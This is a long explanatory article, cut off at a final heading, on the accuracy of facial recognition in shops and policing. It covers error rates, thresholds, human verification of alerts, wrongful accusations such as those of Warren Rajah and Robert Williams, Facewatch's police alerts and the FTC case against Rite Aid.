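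The error rate depends on which errors are counted and what they are divided by. *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial*, published by the consumer group Consumer NZ when only early figures were available, noted that the company counted one mistaken identity in 1,747 alerts. Consumer NZ counted five and divided them by the roughly 875 people whom staff had approached, which gave a rate of about 1 in 175.

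### How the length of the list changes the error rate

Suppose the software compares each visitor with everyone on the list and wrongly matches two strangers once in 10 million comparisons. With 100 people on the list, it will wrongly flag about 1 innocent visitor in 100,000. With 20,000 people on the list, it will flag about 1 in 500.

For short lists and low error rates, the false-alert rate is the error rate per comparison multiplied by the length of the list. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, used this rule in its test of Corsight's software. It had 401 volunteers walk past cameras in London and Cardiff, nearly 4,000 times in all, and compared their faces with about 180,000 police custody photographs. It estimated that, at a threshold used in some police operations, a list of 18,000 would produce a false alert for 1 innocent person in 5,700, and a list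 of 1,800 for 1 in 57,000. That implies about one error in 100 million comparisons, a tenth of the rate in my invented example above.

These estimates rest on only seven false alerts at that threshold, and three volunteers set off all of them. False alerts therefore tend to fall repeatedly on the same people. A regular customer who looks like somebody on the list may set off an alert on many of her visits, while most customers never do.

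A longer list does not always reduce precision, because it also includes more real offenders. The effect depends on whether the people added visit the shop. In a supermarket with a million visits a year and one error per 10 million comparisons, each entry adds about 0.1 false alerts a year. An entry for a man who comes in every week may also add dozens of correct alerts, but one for a man who lives 40 miles away and never visits adds only false ones.

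Suppose people on this supermarket's list visit it a total of 100 times a year. With 100 people on the list, the supermarket will get about 90 correct alerts and 10 false ones, a precision of 90%. With 20,000 people on the list, most of whom never visit, it will get the same 90 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones, a precision of 4%.

This is another reason to keep a separate list for each shop, as in the Foodstuffs supermarkets, because everyone on such a list has been to that shop at least once. A shop that receives other shops' entries should check which of those people have ever set off a correct alert there, and remove those who haven't.

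### Moving the threshold

The National Physical Laboratory also measured how raising the threshold changes the number of false alerts and missed cases. The table applies the laboratory's rates for a list of 18,000 to the supermarket with a million visits, 100 of them by listed people.

| Threshold | Listed people detected | Innocent people flagged | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
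| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 94 | 1,205 | 7% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 92 | 526 | 15% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 89 | 175 | 34% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 87 | 50 | 63% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 would miss seven more visits by listed people and prevent more than 1,100 false alerts. That seems an easy choice for most shops, because a missed thief may take a bottle of whisky, and staff can still catch him without an alert. The last row is the least certain, because it is based on two false alerts, both from one volunteer.

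The best threshold depends on how much harm a miss would do. A Metropolitan Police director suggested that police could use a lower threshold during an emergency such as a terrorist attack, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. Officers looking for an armed attacker might reasonably accept many false alerts to avoid missing him, although each one could bring armed police to an innocent person. The same threshold would be hard to justify for a minor theft, such as stealing cheese.

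Foodstuffs has raised its threshold from 90% since the trial, as both the regulator and the independent evaluator recommended. According to Foodstuffs North Island, the regulator suggested 92.5% and the shops chose 93%.

The trial is evidence that an alert scored at 93% does not have a 93% chance of being right, though the company's term for the score, "accuracy level", may lead people to think it does. Every alert had scored at least 90%, so if the scores were probabilities, staff should have confirmed about nine in ten. They confirmed 69%, and even if all 104 unclear cases were correct, the total would reach only 75%.

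The software calculates the score from two faces alone. The score doesn't depend on how many other faces are on the list or how often listed people visit, though both affect the chance that the alert is correct. The same pair of pictures gets the same score whether thieves come into the shop every day or hardly ever.

Scores from different products are not comparable either. Some police forces have used Corsight's software at a threshold of 55, while South Wales Police usually set theirs at 0.62. Neither threshold means that the police accept being wrong about four times in ten. On Corsight's scale, raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false-alert rate. Foodstuffs raised its threshold by three points on a different company's scale, which could have had a larger or smaller effect. Foodstuffs could find out only by testing its own system.

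### Why shops do worse than the best test results

Suppliers often point to tests by NIST, which regularly compares face recognition algorithms from many companies. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), one of the companies tested, announced in August that it had come first in every type of mugshot search in the latest results, including one against 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors in searches of visa and border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. This is the company's own account of its results, but it shows that the leading software is still improving.

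According to the US National Academies' report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), the best algorithms of 2023 returned the right person in 99.9% of searches against 12 million mugshots. Facial injuries and long-term ageing caused the remaining failures.

This result measures how often the software finds somebody who is in the database. Most people who enter a shop are not on the shop's list, and for them the important number is how often the software wrongly matches a stranger. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) distinguishes between investigation and identification. In an investigation, the software returns the most similar faces whatever their scores, and a person examines them. In identification, it returns only faces that score above a threshold, as a shop system does. A high success rate in investigation does not guarantee few false alerts in identification.

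The photographs also differ. People stand still for a mugshot and face the camera in even light, while shoppers look down at their phones, turn towards the shelves and walk through glare from the entrance. According to the National Academies' report, accuracy "falls off sharply" when photographs are not taken under such controlled conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors in NIST's tests at about 1 in 1,000, depending on conditions, but describes accuracy on surveillance images as much lower and harder to measure.

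In a shop, the picture on the watchlist may also be poor. Foodstuffs takes its pictures from CCTV, and the regulator said the company should have checked for low-quality images before the trial began, according to Sagen. A blurred picture makes it harder for the software to tell people apart and for staff to confirm the match.

NIST also tests some less controlled photographs. Foodstuffs says NIST found its software highly accurate on "wild" images, for which people had not posed. Such a test is more relevant to a supermarket than a mugshot test, but it doesn't cover a particular shop's cameras, watchlist and threshold. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022) makes the system's owner responsible for working out how NIST's results relate to the system it runs.

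The same software can perform differently under different conditions. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, Corsight's software detected 84% of listed volunteers on one day in Oxford Street and 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus. Cambridge University researchers also tested it at a threshold of 55, and it correctly identified just over half of the people on the list, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. The laboratory's rates may have been higher partly because it had asked its volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera.

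False matches were extremely rare in the Cambridge tests, and Essex Police have reported none since they resumed using the software. Over 22 deployments, they had 173 alerts from 353,000 attempted matches. If each attempted match was one person passing the camera, the laboratory's estimate for a list of 1,800 implies about six false alerts. Essex may have used a shorter list or a higher threshold, or officers may have failed to recognise some false matches.

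## Checking an alert before anyone is accused

Shops know that some alerts are wrong, so they tell staff to check each one before acting on it. To check a face recognition alert, staff make two comparisons, and they can get either one wrong.

Staff first compare the watchlist picture with the one the camera just took at the door, to check whether both show the same person. They then have to find that person in the shop by comparing the door picture with the shoppers they see. The second comparison should be easier, because the door picture is only minutes old and may show the person's coat and bag. But a busy manager may glance at the picture on her phone, then walk down the aisle and make the comparison from memory.

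Staff can't tell from either comparison whether the watchlist entry is true. Both would have confirmed a match for Byron Long, and he would still have been thrown out for a theft he hadn't committed.

### Three people the checks failed

Warren Rajah was shopping at the Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle, south London, in early 2026 when three members of staff came up to him. According to SmarterArticles, one of them looked from her phone to his face twice, then nodded to her colleagues. They took his shopping and told him to leave.

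Facewatch later said Rajah had never been on its database and had not set off any alerts. Sainsbury's said the system had detected an offender entering the shop and staff had then approached the wrong person. Both statements appear in Asian Trader's *Debate heats up over facial tech as innocent shopper left humiliated*. Rajah told reporters that staff had acted as his "judge, jury and executioner" and were not trained well enough to handle the alerts.

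If this account is right, staff did carry out the check, but somebody twice compared Rajah with a picture of another man and decided they were the same person. She may have had only a poor image if her phone showed the watchlist picture, but if it showed the door picture, the man's clothes should have revealed the mistake.

Sainsbury's said at the time that this was the first case of a store manager wrongly approaching a shopper, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's removes innocent shopper misidentified as offender*, and it gave managers at the shop more training. In August, managers at the East Dulwich branch wrongly approached another shopper, Matt Arnold. He had scanned his shopping and loyalty card at a self-checkout and was waiting for someone to approve an alcohol purchase when two managers told him they could not serve him because of an incident "earlier in the week".

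Arnold pointed out that shoplifters don't usually fill a basket, scan it and then scan their loyalty card. Some might, but his behaviour was a good reason to look at the pictures again before throwing him out. Asian Trader reported that the companies again said the alert was correct and blamed the staff.

A different mistake affected a young woman in Manchester, who spoke to the BBC under the name Sara. In February 2024 she went into a Home Bargains for some chocolate, and in less than a minute a worker called her a thief. Staff searched her bag, led her out and told her that every shop using the facial recognition technology had banned her. The BBC's *'I was misidentified as shoplifter by facial recognition tech'* (2024) reports that Facewatch later wrote to her and acknowledged an error. The company would not discuss the case with the BBC.

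Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that supported Sara's legal action, says in *Landmark legal challenges launched against facial recognition after police and retailer misidentifications* (2024) that Facewatch admitted its system had misidentified her. The company's own face specialist had made the same mistake, and the shop's staff did not catch it either.

Her case is easy to confuse with that of Danielle Horan, whom staff also ejected from a Home Bargains in Greater Manchester, a year later. The software recognised Horan correctly, but the shop had put her on the watchlist for supposedly not paying for about £10 worth of toilet rolls. She checked her bank account and found she had paid for them, Asian Trader reported.

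| Person | What went wrong | What the companies called it | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren Rajah | Staff approached someone other than the person flagged | Human error | Comparing him with the door picture |
| Matt Arnold | The same, on the companies' account | Human error | Comparing him with the door picture |
| Sara | Software and an analyst mistook her for someone else | An error by Facewatch | Comparing her face with the watchlist picture |
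| Danielle Horan | The shop made a wrong watchlist entry | Human error | Checking the till record before enrolment |
| Byron Long | The shop made a wrong watchlist entry | Human error | Watching the footage before enrolment |

### Is it human error?

The companies have a reasonable case. Rajah was not on the watchlist and the software never flagged him, so even a perfect matching algorithm would not have helped him. If staff approach the wrong customer, the sensible remedy is to train the staff. Facewatch can also suspend a shop's alerts while the retailer does this training, as it did in East Dulwich.

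Shops also ejected the wrong people long before they had this software. Guards worked from memory or from photographs pinned up in a back office. An alert with a fresh picture gives them more information, so a guard who acts on an alert may be less likely to be wrong than one who acts on a hunch. The publicised mistakes are also few compared with the number of alerts, which averaged 1,415 a day in 2025, according to Asian Trader.

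Even if all of this is true, Rajah would have finished his shopping without the alert, because nobody had noticed him doing anything wrong. Because of the alert, staff believed a thief was in the building and had to find him themselves, and they mistook Rajah for him.

A company that sends half a million of these messages a year can expect some recipients to pick the wrong person. After the Arnold case, Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, called such mistakes "inevitable" when a national retailer runs so many identity checks (Big Brother Watch, *Sainsbury's pause live facial recognition in one shop following an error*, 2026).

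In the New Zealand supermarket trial, staff are known to have approached the wrong person nine times in 1,742 alerts, or about once in 190. At that rate, Facewatch's 516,739 alerts in 2025 would have led to roughly 2,700 wrongful approaches, or seven a day. The true number could be much lower, because Facewatch's analysts are supposed to remove some false alerts before shops see them, and British staff may ignore more of the alerts they get. It could also be higher, because British shops may check less carefully than supermarkets with a regulator watching them. The few cases reported in newspapers are a poor guide to how often wrongful approaches happen.

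After the Arnold case, Sainsbury's blamed human error and, in the same statement, reassured customers that a trained manager reviews every match. If that review is a reason to trust the system, the manager's mistakes should count against the system too.

Once a shop requires a person to confirm every match, it can describe any wrongful accusation as human error, because the person checking should have caught the mistake. This seems to have happened in New Zealand. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reports that all nine wrongful approaches were attributable to human error. But when only five cases of mistaken identity had come to light, Consumer NZ wrote that staff had followed an incorrect match by the software in each one. If those five are among the nine, at least five of the wrongful approaches began with a software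 error that staff failed to correct.

"Human error" therefore accurately describes what happened to Rajah, but to fix the problem, a shop needs to know which comparison failed and whether the person making it had a usable picture and enough time. TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'* collected more such cases in October 2026, including that of a woman whom staff at a Budgens accused of stealing "loads of meat" a week earlier, although she and her husband had not been to the shop for months. The article complains of a "dizzying lack of clarity" over who is to blame.

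### Two people checking each alert

Foodstuffs North Island tried to prevent such mistakes in its 2024 trial by having two trained staff members verify each face match before anyone approached the customer. New Zealand's Office of the Privacy Commissioner wanted this check to be a real human decision and warned against a "computer says yes" attitude.

The check seems to have kept most false alerts from leading to an approach. Staff did not confirm 534 of the 1,742 alerts, and if they had approached all of those people, there would have been hundreds of wrongful approaches. RNZ reports nine wrongful approaches, including two in which staff asked the shopper to leave. In some of the 534 cases, the person had probably left before staff could look at them, so the check wasn't what prevented an approach.

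Sagen quotes a different count from the regulator's full report, in which the regulator estimates that the check failed up to 13 times. That estimate includes both cases where staff approached a customer before two people had verified the match and cases where staff found out afterwards that they had the wrong person. A shop could break the two-person rule and still be right about the customer, which may be why 13 is higher than nine.

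Sagen counts 117 potential failures by adding these 13 to the 104 alerts whose notes were too poor to judge. That is a fair upper limit but a poor estimate, because an employee who forgot to record the result did not necessarily accuse an innocent person.

Nine mistakes among the roughly 875 people whom staff approached would be an error rate of 1%, while 117 would be 13%. A shop might reasonably accept a rate of 1% but would probably have to stop using the system at 13%. Without the missing notes, no one can tell which rate is closer to the truth.

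Even the 1,208 confirmed matches may include mistakes. Staff confirmed them by comparing faces, so if both employees were wrong and the customer left without arguing, the shop would have recorded a correct match. People who are late for work or don't speak much English may well leave without arguing.

Two of the misidentifications did serious harm, and Foodstuffs responded by changing its threshold, image quality, alert checks and training, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. In one serious case, the regulator listed the failure to check for low-quality images among four contributing factors.

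The trial's independent evaluator also judged that the technology had most likely led staff to approach more innocent people than they would have without it, because they approached more people overall. Sagen quotes this judgement from the regulator's report.

The number of people wrongly accused can rise even if each approach becomes more reliable. Suppose guards working from memory approach 200 people in six months and are wrong about 3% of them, which is six people. With alerts they approach 875 people and are wrong about 1%, which is about nine. The retailer could truthfully report a two-thirds drop in its error rate while its critics truthfully reported a 50% rise in the number of innocent people accused. All of these figures except the 875 are invented, and the evaluator's view was a judgement rather than a measurement. Still, anyone comparing guards with software needs the number of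 wrongful approaches as well as the rate.

### When a second check adds little

Suppose two employees each wrongly accept 9% of false alerts. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both accept 9% of 9%, or fewer than 1 in 100, but employees' mistakes are usually related.

Suppose the software sends 1,000 false alerts. In 900 of them the two faces are plainly different, and every employee will reject them. In the other 100 the faces are so alike that each employee accepts 90% of them. One employee will wrongly accept 90 alerts, and a second employee who checks those 90 will accept 81. The second check prevents nine mistakes, whereas multiplying the first employee's 9% error rate by itself would predict that only about eight mistakes remain.

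Face recognition produces exactly this kind of difficult case, because the software picks out the people who look most like somebody on the list. The second employee often knows that her colleague has already said yes, too, which makes it harder to say no. (A second AI model that reviews the same log as the first could fail in the same way.)

A check is more useful if it uses information the software didn't have. Staff could look at the person's clothes, watch the footage of the original theft, or ask the person's name if the watchlist entry includes one. The second employee to check the alert could give her opinion before hearing the first's. A retailer could also test its checkers by occasionally sending them two pictures it knows show different people, and counting how often they accept them as a match.

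### Photo line-ups after a face search

Police have made the same mistake with more serious results. In October 2018 a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Police ran a face recognition search on a still from the shop's surveillance video, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. They put his picture in a line-up with five others and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had only watched the video.

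Officers arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When they showed him the picture of the thief, he held it up next to his face to show that it was someone else. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The police's two pieces of evidence, a face search and a contractor's identification, were not independent. The contractor compared the same video with a photograph that the software had chosen because it resembled the man in the video, so she was likely to pick Williams whether or not he was the thief.

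An ordinary line-up can be good evidence because the police have some other reason to suspect the person in it, such as a fingerprint or a car number plate. If they have the wrong man, he will usually look no more like the thief than the other five people do. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one 10% of the time. If the police thought the chance of guilt was 50% before the line-up, her picking the suspect raises it to 86%. But if software found the suspect by searching for people who look like the thief, and witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, her choice raises the chance of guilt only from 50% to 55%.

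A bigger database makes this worse, because it is more likely to contain someone who looks very similar to the thief. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that British police search their national database of over 19 million custody images more than 25,000 times a month. A search of that many faces may well turn up a lookalike even if the thief has never been arrested.

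Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime before holding such a line-up. The city also agreed to train its officers in the risks of the technology, and to review cases since 2017 in which police had used it to get an arrest warrant.

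The rule about line-ups is the most useful part of the settlement. If the settlement had required only "further evidence", an officer could have pointed to the contractor's identification and arrested Williams anyway. But under this rule, police may have to leave a case unsolved when the only evidence is the thief's face on a video. That seems acceptable for a theft of watches, but harder to accept when the suspect has killed someone.

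Police elsewhere have continued to make similar arrests. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a woman reported that a man had exposed himself to her. Face recognition software had returned Williams as a possible match, and she had picked him out of a line-up. He was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described. Her description was independent evidence against the match, because she gave it before the software suggested anyone. Williams spent more than two days in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case in July.

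In January 2026, Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton over a burglary in Milton Keynes, and held him for nearly 10 hours. Choudhury told Liberty Investigates that he now expects the police to come for him "if a brown person in Scotland robs a bank". The force said the investigating officer had made his own visual comparison after the software found the match. This human check used the same two faces that the software had compared.

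Police in Jacksonville, Florida, have also wrongly arrested people after face searches. According to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026), officers treated the software's possible matches as probable cause, the standard of evidence American police need for an arrest, when the matches were only leads for an investigation.

Ejecting a customer from a shop does much less damage than arresting him, and supermarket managers aren't expected to run criminal investigations. But a manager can apply a simple version of the Detroit rule. If the only evidence against a customer is that his face resembles one on a watchlist, she can watch him and let him pay for his shopping.

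### How people compare faces

People are good at recognising the faces of friends and relatives but much worse with strangers. Several experiments have found that suggesting a wrong answer makes them even less accurate.

White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested the kind of system that passport offices use to detect fraud. The software picked the most similar faces from a large database, and people had to decide whether any of these faces belonged to the person in the application. They were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, although a group of highly trained specialists was 20 percentage points more accurate. Experience of checking alerts therefore doesn't necessarily make someone good at it, and a shop's "trained manager" may be no better at it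 than a customer.

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human-Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces already labelled as the same person or different people. Most of the labels were right. When a label was wrong, people's own answers became less accurate in all three experiments.

*Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) found that people do this because an earlier decision changes how much resemblance they need to call two faces a match. In the study, 376 volunteers rated how similar two faces were, and some were told what a computer or another person had already decided. These volunteers needed less resemblance if the decision was "same" and more if it was "different". They were still as good as the others at telling similar pairs from different ones, which suggests they hadn't stopped looking carefully. The decision had an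 equally strong effect whether it came from a computer or a person, even though the volunteers trusted people less.

Telling shop staff to pay more attention would not remove their bias toward trusting an alert. When two employees check the same alert, the first employee's decision can sway the second as easily as the machine can. Hiding that decision from the second employee would be a better remedy.

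A fourth experiment suggests that human checks may get worse as the software improves. *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected* (Papesh and Goldinger, 2014) varied how often two photographs showed different people. People missed a larger share of the mismatches when these made up 10% of the pairs than when they made up half. Letting people correct their answers or look at the faces again did not solve the problem. If Facewatch's alerts really are right 4,999 times in 5,000, a manager could check alerts for years without seeing a wrong match, which would probably make her more likely to miss one.

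The volunteers in these experiments knew that nobody would suffer if they were wrong. A manager about to accuse a customer may be more careful, but also more hurried. Fussey and Murray (2019) watched police officers check real alerts for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Of the 42 alerts they examined, officers rejected 16 and accepted 26. Four of the people in the accepted alerts disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22, only eight of whom were the right person.

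If all 16 rejections were correct, there were at least 30 false alerts, and the officers caught about half of them. The software was much worse than today's, and 42 alerts is a small sample, so the proportions may be different now. But like the experiments and the supermarkets in New Zealand, the trial supports the conclusion that a human check removes many false alerts. Retailers should use one, but they should not assume that it removes nearly all of them.

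### Alerting the police in four seconds

Facewatch's plan to alert the police directly leaves less time to check an alert. The system is meant to alert officers in four seconds on average, according to Asian Trader's *Facewatch to launch UK-first real-time police alert capability*. In January, Facewatch's alerts to shops took nine seconds on average, Biometric Update reported.

There is a good argument for alerting the police immediately. Nick Fisher, Facewatch's chief executive, says a growing number of repeat offenders threaten shop workers with weapons. A shop assistant should not have to walk up to a man with a knife to compare him with a photograph, and police who hear about him at once may arrive before he hurts anyone. Facewatch also says it will limit police alerts to the most serious offenders, so there should be far fewer than the 50,000 alerts a month it sends to shops.

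But four seconds is very little time for a human check. An analyst would have less than four seconds on average to open two pictures, compare them and decide, if Facewatch's analysts verify these matches the way they are supposed to verify alerts to shops and the average includes their work. Or many alerts may go out without an analyst seeing them first, which the company's privacy notice appears to allow for high-scoring matches.

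The shop's staff cannot check the alert in that time either, because it would reach the police before a manager could look at her phone. If she then saw that the match was wrong, she would have to call off the police, and it is not clear how.

Police officers could check the alert themselves. In police face recognition operations, an officer compares the two images before deciding what to do, according to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*. That officer is usually a few yards from the camera and can see the person who has just walked past. Officers who drive to a shop will arrive several minutes later and have to find the person among the customers, the step that Sainsbury's staff got wrong with Rajah.

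Police may also be slow to accept that they have the wrong person. In February 2024 they stopped Shaun Thompson, a youth worker, near London Bridge after a false alert from their own cameras. They held him for 20 minutes, according to the BBC, or almost 30, according to Big Brother Watch. Big Brother Watch also says that he had shown them several identity documents and that they kept asking for his fingerprints. He told the BBC that they let him go only after he handed over a copy of his passport. The BBC understood that the system might have confused him with a relative.

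Some people object to real-time police alerts even if every match is right. Asian Trader's *Privacy campaigners criticise Facewatch's real-time police alerts* quotes Charlie Whelton, of the civil liberties group Liberty, as saying that "it's not against the law to walk into a shop", whatever somebody has done before. Police can arrest someone who is wanted or who has broken a court order to stay away. Otherwise, officers may arrive to find a person who is just shopping, and the watchlist entry may be no more than a shop worker's report.

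Facewatch began testing its new platform, Facewatch Live, on 23 October 2026. SmarterArticles describes it as a free service that assembles incident reports, footage and witness statements into case files for police forces. Facewatch has declined to say which forces, or how many, accept the files. Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026) objects that people will not know when the company has sent their picture. SmarterArticles reports that the four-second alerts were also being piloted by November, though nobody has published a list of who receives them.

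A case file is much less worrying than an instant alert, because a detective can take a day to watch the footage and talk to the witness. Before an instant alert goes to the police, Facewatch could have a second analyst compare the faces without seeing the first analyst's decision, and have somebody read the original incident report. These checks might take a minute or two. Staff threatened with a knife can dial 999 without waiting for Facewatch, and when a man has only walked through the door, the police can wait to find out whether he is the right man.

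## Recording errors and clearing the people accused

A retailer can learn about its false alerts from staff records of how each alert turned out and from complaints by the people accused. Each source reveals mistakes that the other misses. Staff who compare two pictures may notice that the software has matched the wrong person, but when the match is right and the watchlist entry is false, often only the accused person knows about the mistake.

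According to a US government lawsuit, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid did a poor job of recording its face recognition system's errors and of clearing the people accused. The lawsuit gives an unusually detailed account of how the system worked.

### The case against Rite Aid

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Rite Aid of using face recognition without taking reasonable steps to protect customers from false alerts. The chain had used it in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020, according to the FTC's press release. In May 2023 the FTC had warned businesses about how they collected and used biometric information, such as pictures of faces, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the case, *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023).

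Steve Alder, editor of the medical privacy publication HIPAA Journal, quotes Rite Aid as saying that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the FTC's allegations about face recognition. The company described the system as a pilot in a limited number of shops and said it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on the evidence. But many of the FTC's figures appear to come from the company's own alert records, which makes them harder to dispute than claims about what managers should have known.

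Rite Aid bought its software from one supplier and later switched to another. The first supplier's contract made no promises about accuracy and disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification, so Rite Aid would have to find out for itself how often the alerts were wrong. Such disclaimers are common in software contracts and aren't evidence that the product was bad. The second supplier's alerts included the words "PROBABLE match" and advice to use discretion. The FTC says Rite Aid got no test results from either company.

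Rite Aid had a good opportunity to measure false alerts during its first pilot, in a small number of shops. For example, if staff had properly checked 200 alerts and found that 60 were false, the company would have known that the software's precision was about 70%, give or take 6 percentage points. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid instead expanded the system without measuring false alerts. An internal presentation in favour of the expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

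Rite Aid trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" in its face recognition watchlist, which grew to at least tens of thousands of people. The company generally kept their pictures indefinitely. Some pictures came from CCTV or employees' phones, and others were photographs of driving licences or of video screens. The company's written standards required even lighting, no glasses and a view of both ears, but staff regularly ignored them. One employee told the supplier that most of the images from the face recognition cameras were inadequate. The cameras did not adjust to changing daylight, and many incidents happened at night, when the pictures were worst.

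A bad picture can cause many false alerts within a day. An executive once complained to the supplier that an entry from earlier the same day had already caused "dozens of false alerts". The instruction to staff on that entry was to contact the police.

Staff received the two pictures and an instruction on their phones, but usually not the similarity score. A low score would have given them a reason to look again, because the FTC says that low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false. Still, leaving out the score is easier to defend than the other practices, since people may mistake it for a probability.

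Most entries carried the instruction "Approach and Identify". Staff were supposed to call out the name on the entry, ask the person to leave, and phone the police if he refused. Calling out a name is a decent check, since an innocent stranger probably won't answer to it. But by July 2020 most entries had no name, and staff recorded thousands of times they had told somebody to leave because of a nameless entry.

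Some entries had the milder instruction to observe the person or offer customer service, but staff recorded asking these people to leave more often than observing them. Rite Aid's policy was to give staff an hour or two of training, mostly on using the software and adding entries, and the company rarely checked that anyone had completed it. Employees acting on a false alert stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl, whose mother told the company that she had missed work because her daughter was so upset.

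Rite Aid could have discovered much of this from its own data. Staff had recorded that they were ejecting people they were only supposed to watch, and a manager who read those entries each week would have seen the problem. Records of outcomes therefore help check the staff as well as the software.

### When most outcomes are missing

Rite Aid's first system had no way to record what happened after an alert. The second let employees record outcomes, such as that the alert was a "Bad Match" or that they had asked the customer to leave. Company policy required staff to record an outcome for every alert, but between December 2019 and July 2020 they recorded none for about two thirds of them. They still reported thousands of false alerts in those eight months.

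With so many gaps in the records, nobody can calculate the software's precision. Suppose a chain gets 3,000 alerts, and staff record outcomes for 1,000 of them, 600 correct and 400 false. Precision is 60% among the recorded alerts, but across all 3,000 it could be anywhere from 20%, if the other 2,000 were all false, to 87%, if they were all correct. Staff who are too busy to record an outcome may also have been too busy to check the match, so the unrecorded alerts could easily be false more often than the recorded ones.

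A retailer can fix this without requiring staff to keep perfect records. Each month, it can pick 100 of the alerts with missing records at random and have someone compare the pictures. If 50 of the 100 are false, about half of the 2,000 probably are too. The retailer would have to keep the pictures long enough to check them. Facewatch keeps alerts for seven days, so it would have to take its sample every week.

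The form itself also matters. "Asked the customer to leave" describes what the employee did, but does not show whether she had the right person. A better record would keep several facts separate:

- whether the two faces matched, and who decided this
- what staff then did
- whether anything other than the face confirmed who the person was
- whether the person disputed the match or the original accusation

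The accused person's denial is easy to leave out of the record, because an employee who has just thrown someone out has little reason to write it down. But if several people dispute the same watchlist entry, its picture may be bad, and if one person shows a receipt, the original accusation may be false.

### Alerts that could not all be right

A retailer can find some false alerts without asking staff. During one five-day period, Rite Aid's software sent more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops for a single watchlist entry. The alerts included hundreds each in New York and Los Angeles, more than 100 in Philadelphia, and others in cities such as Seattle and Detroit. In several cases, staff responded by asking customers to leave.

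The FTC describes three other entries in detail.

| Where staff made the entry | Number of alerts | Where the alerts occurred | Outcomes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bronx, New York, May 2020 | Over 1,000 by July 2020 | Over 99% in or near Los Angeles | Fewer than 3%, all "Bad Match" |
| Near Seattle, November 2019 | Hundreds by July 2020 | Over half in or near New York City, a quarter around Los Angeles, under 10% in or near Seattle | A minority, over three quarters of them "Bad Match" |
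| Norfolk, Virginia, November 2019 | Hundreds by July 2020 | Mostly in or near Detroit, New York City and Philadelphia | A minority, including over 100 "Bad Match" |

The Bronx entry produced nearly 5% of all Rite Aid's alerts in that period, and removing that one picture would have prevented them.

Staff recorded outcomes for at most about 30 of the entry's alerts, and every one was a bad match. Even those few records were enough for a manager to see, without calculating anything, that the entry was unreliable. If as many as a tenth of its alerts had been correct, the chance of 30 bad matches in a row would have been only about 4%, assuming the recorded alerts were typical.

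Banks look for payments made with one card in two distant places at nearly the same time, and a retailer can do the same with faces. The software takes each pair of alerts for one watchlist entry and divides the distance between the shops by the time between the alerts. If the resulting speed is higher than an airliner's, at least one of the alerts must be false. The check doesn't show which one, so the software should suspend the entry until somebody has looked at both.

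Alerts can also be suspect when the journey between them was possible. On at least four occasions, the Bronx entry set off alerts in both New York and California within 24 hours. The flight takes about six hours, so one such pair would not prove an error. But it is hard to believe that one shoplifter flew across the country four times and also caused a thousand alerts around Los Angeles. The FTC counted more than 2,000 Rite Aid alerts in eight months that implied impossible or implausible travel.

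Retailers can also limit alerts to shops within a set distance of the one that made the entry. Over 5,000 of Rite Aid's alerts in the same eight months occurred more than 100 miles away, and staff complained about how many of these were false. A 100-mile limit would have prevented all 5,000 or more alerts, but it would also have missed any thieves who travelled that far. A retailer could make exceptions for gangs known to travel between cities.

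A third check is to limit how many alerts one entry can trigger. The 900 alerts in five days amount to 180 a day, or one every eight minutes on average. If the software had suspended any entry after 10 alerts in a day, at that rate it would have stopped this one within about an hour and a half and prevented roughly 890 alerts.

A limit based only on the number of alerts could protect a thief who visits the same shop several times a day. A limit on the number of shops or cities would be better, because nobody steals from 130 pharmacies across the United States in five days, whereas a man who returns to one pharmacy every afternoon may be the person the entry was for.

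These checks work best on pictures so poor that they resemble hundreds of people. They would not have helped a woman who looks like a local shoplifter, because her alerts would come from one or two shops near her home, just as the shoplifter's would. The checks also would not catch a false accusation like the one against Byron Long.

### The rules for using face recognition again

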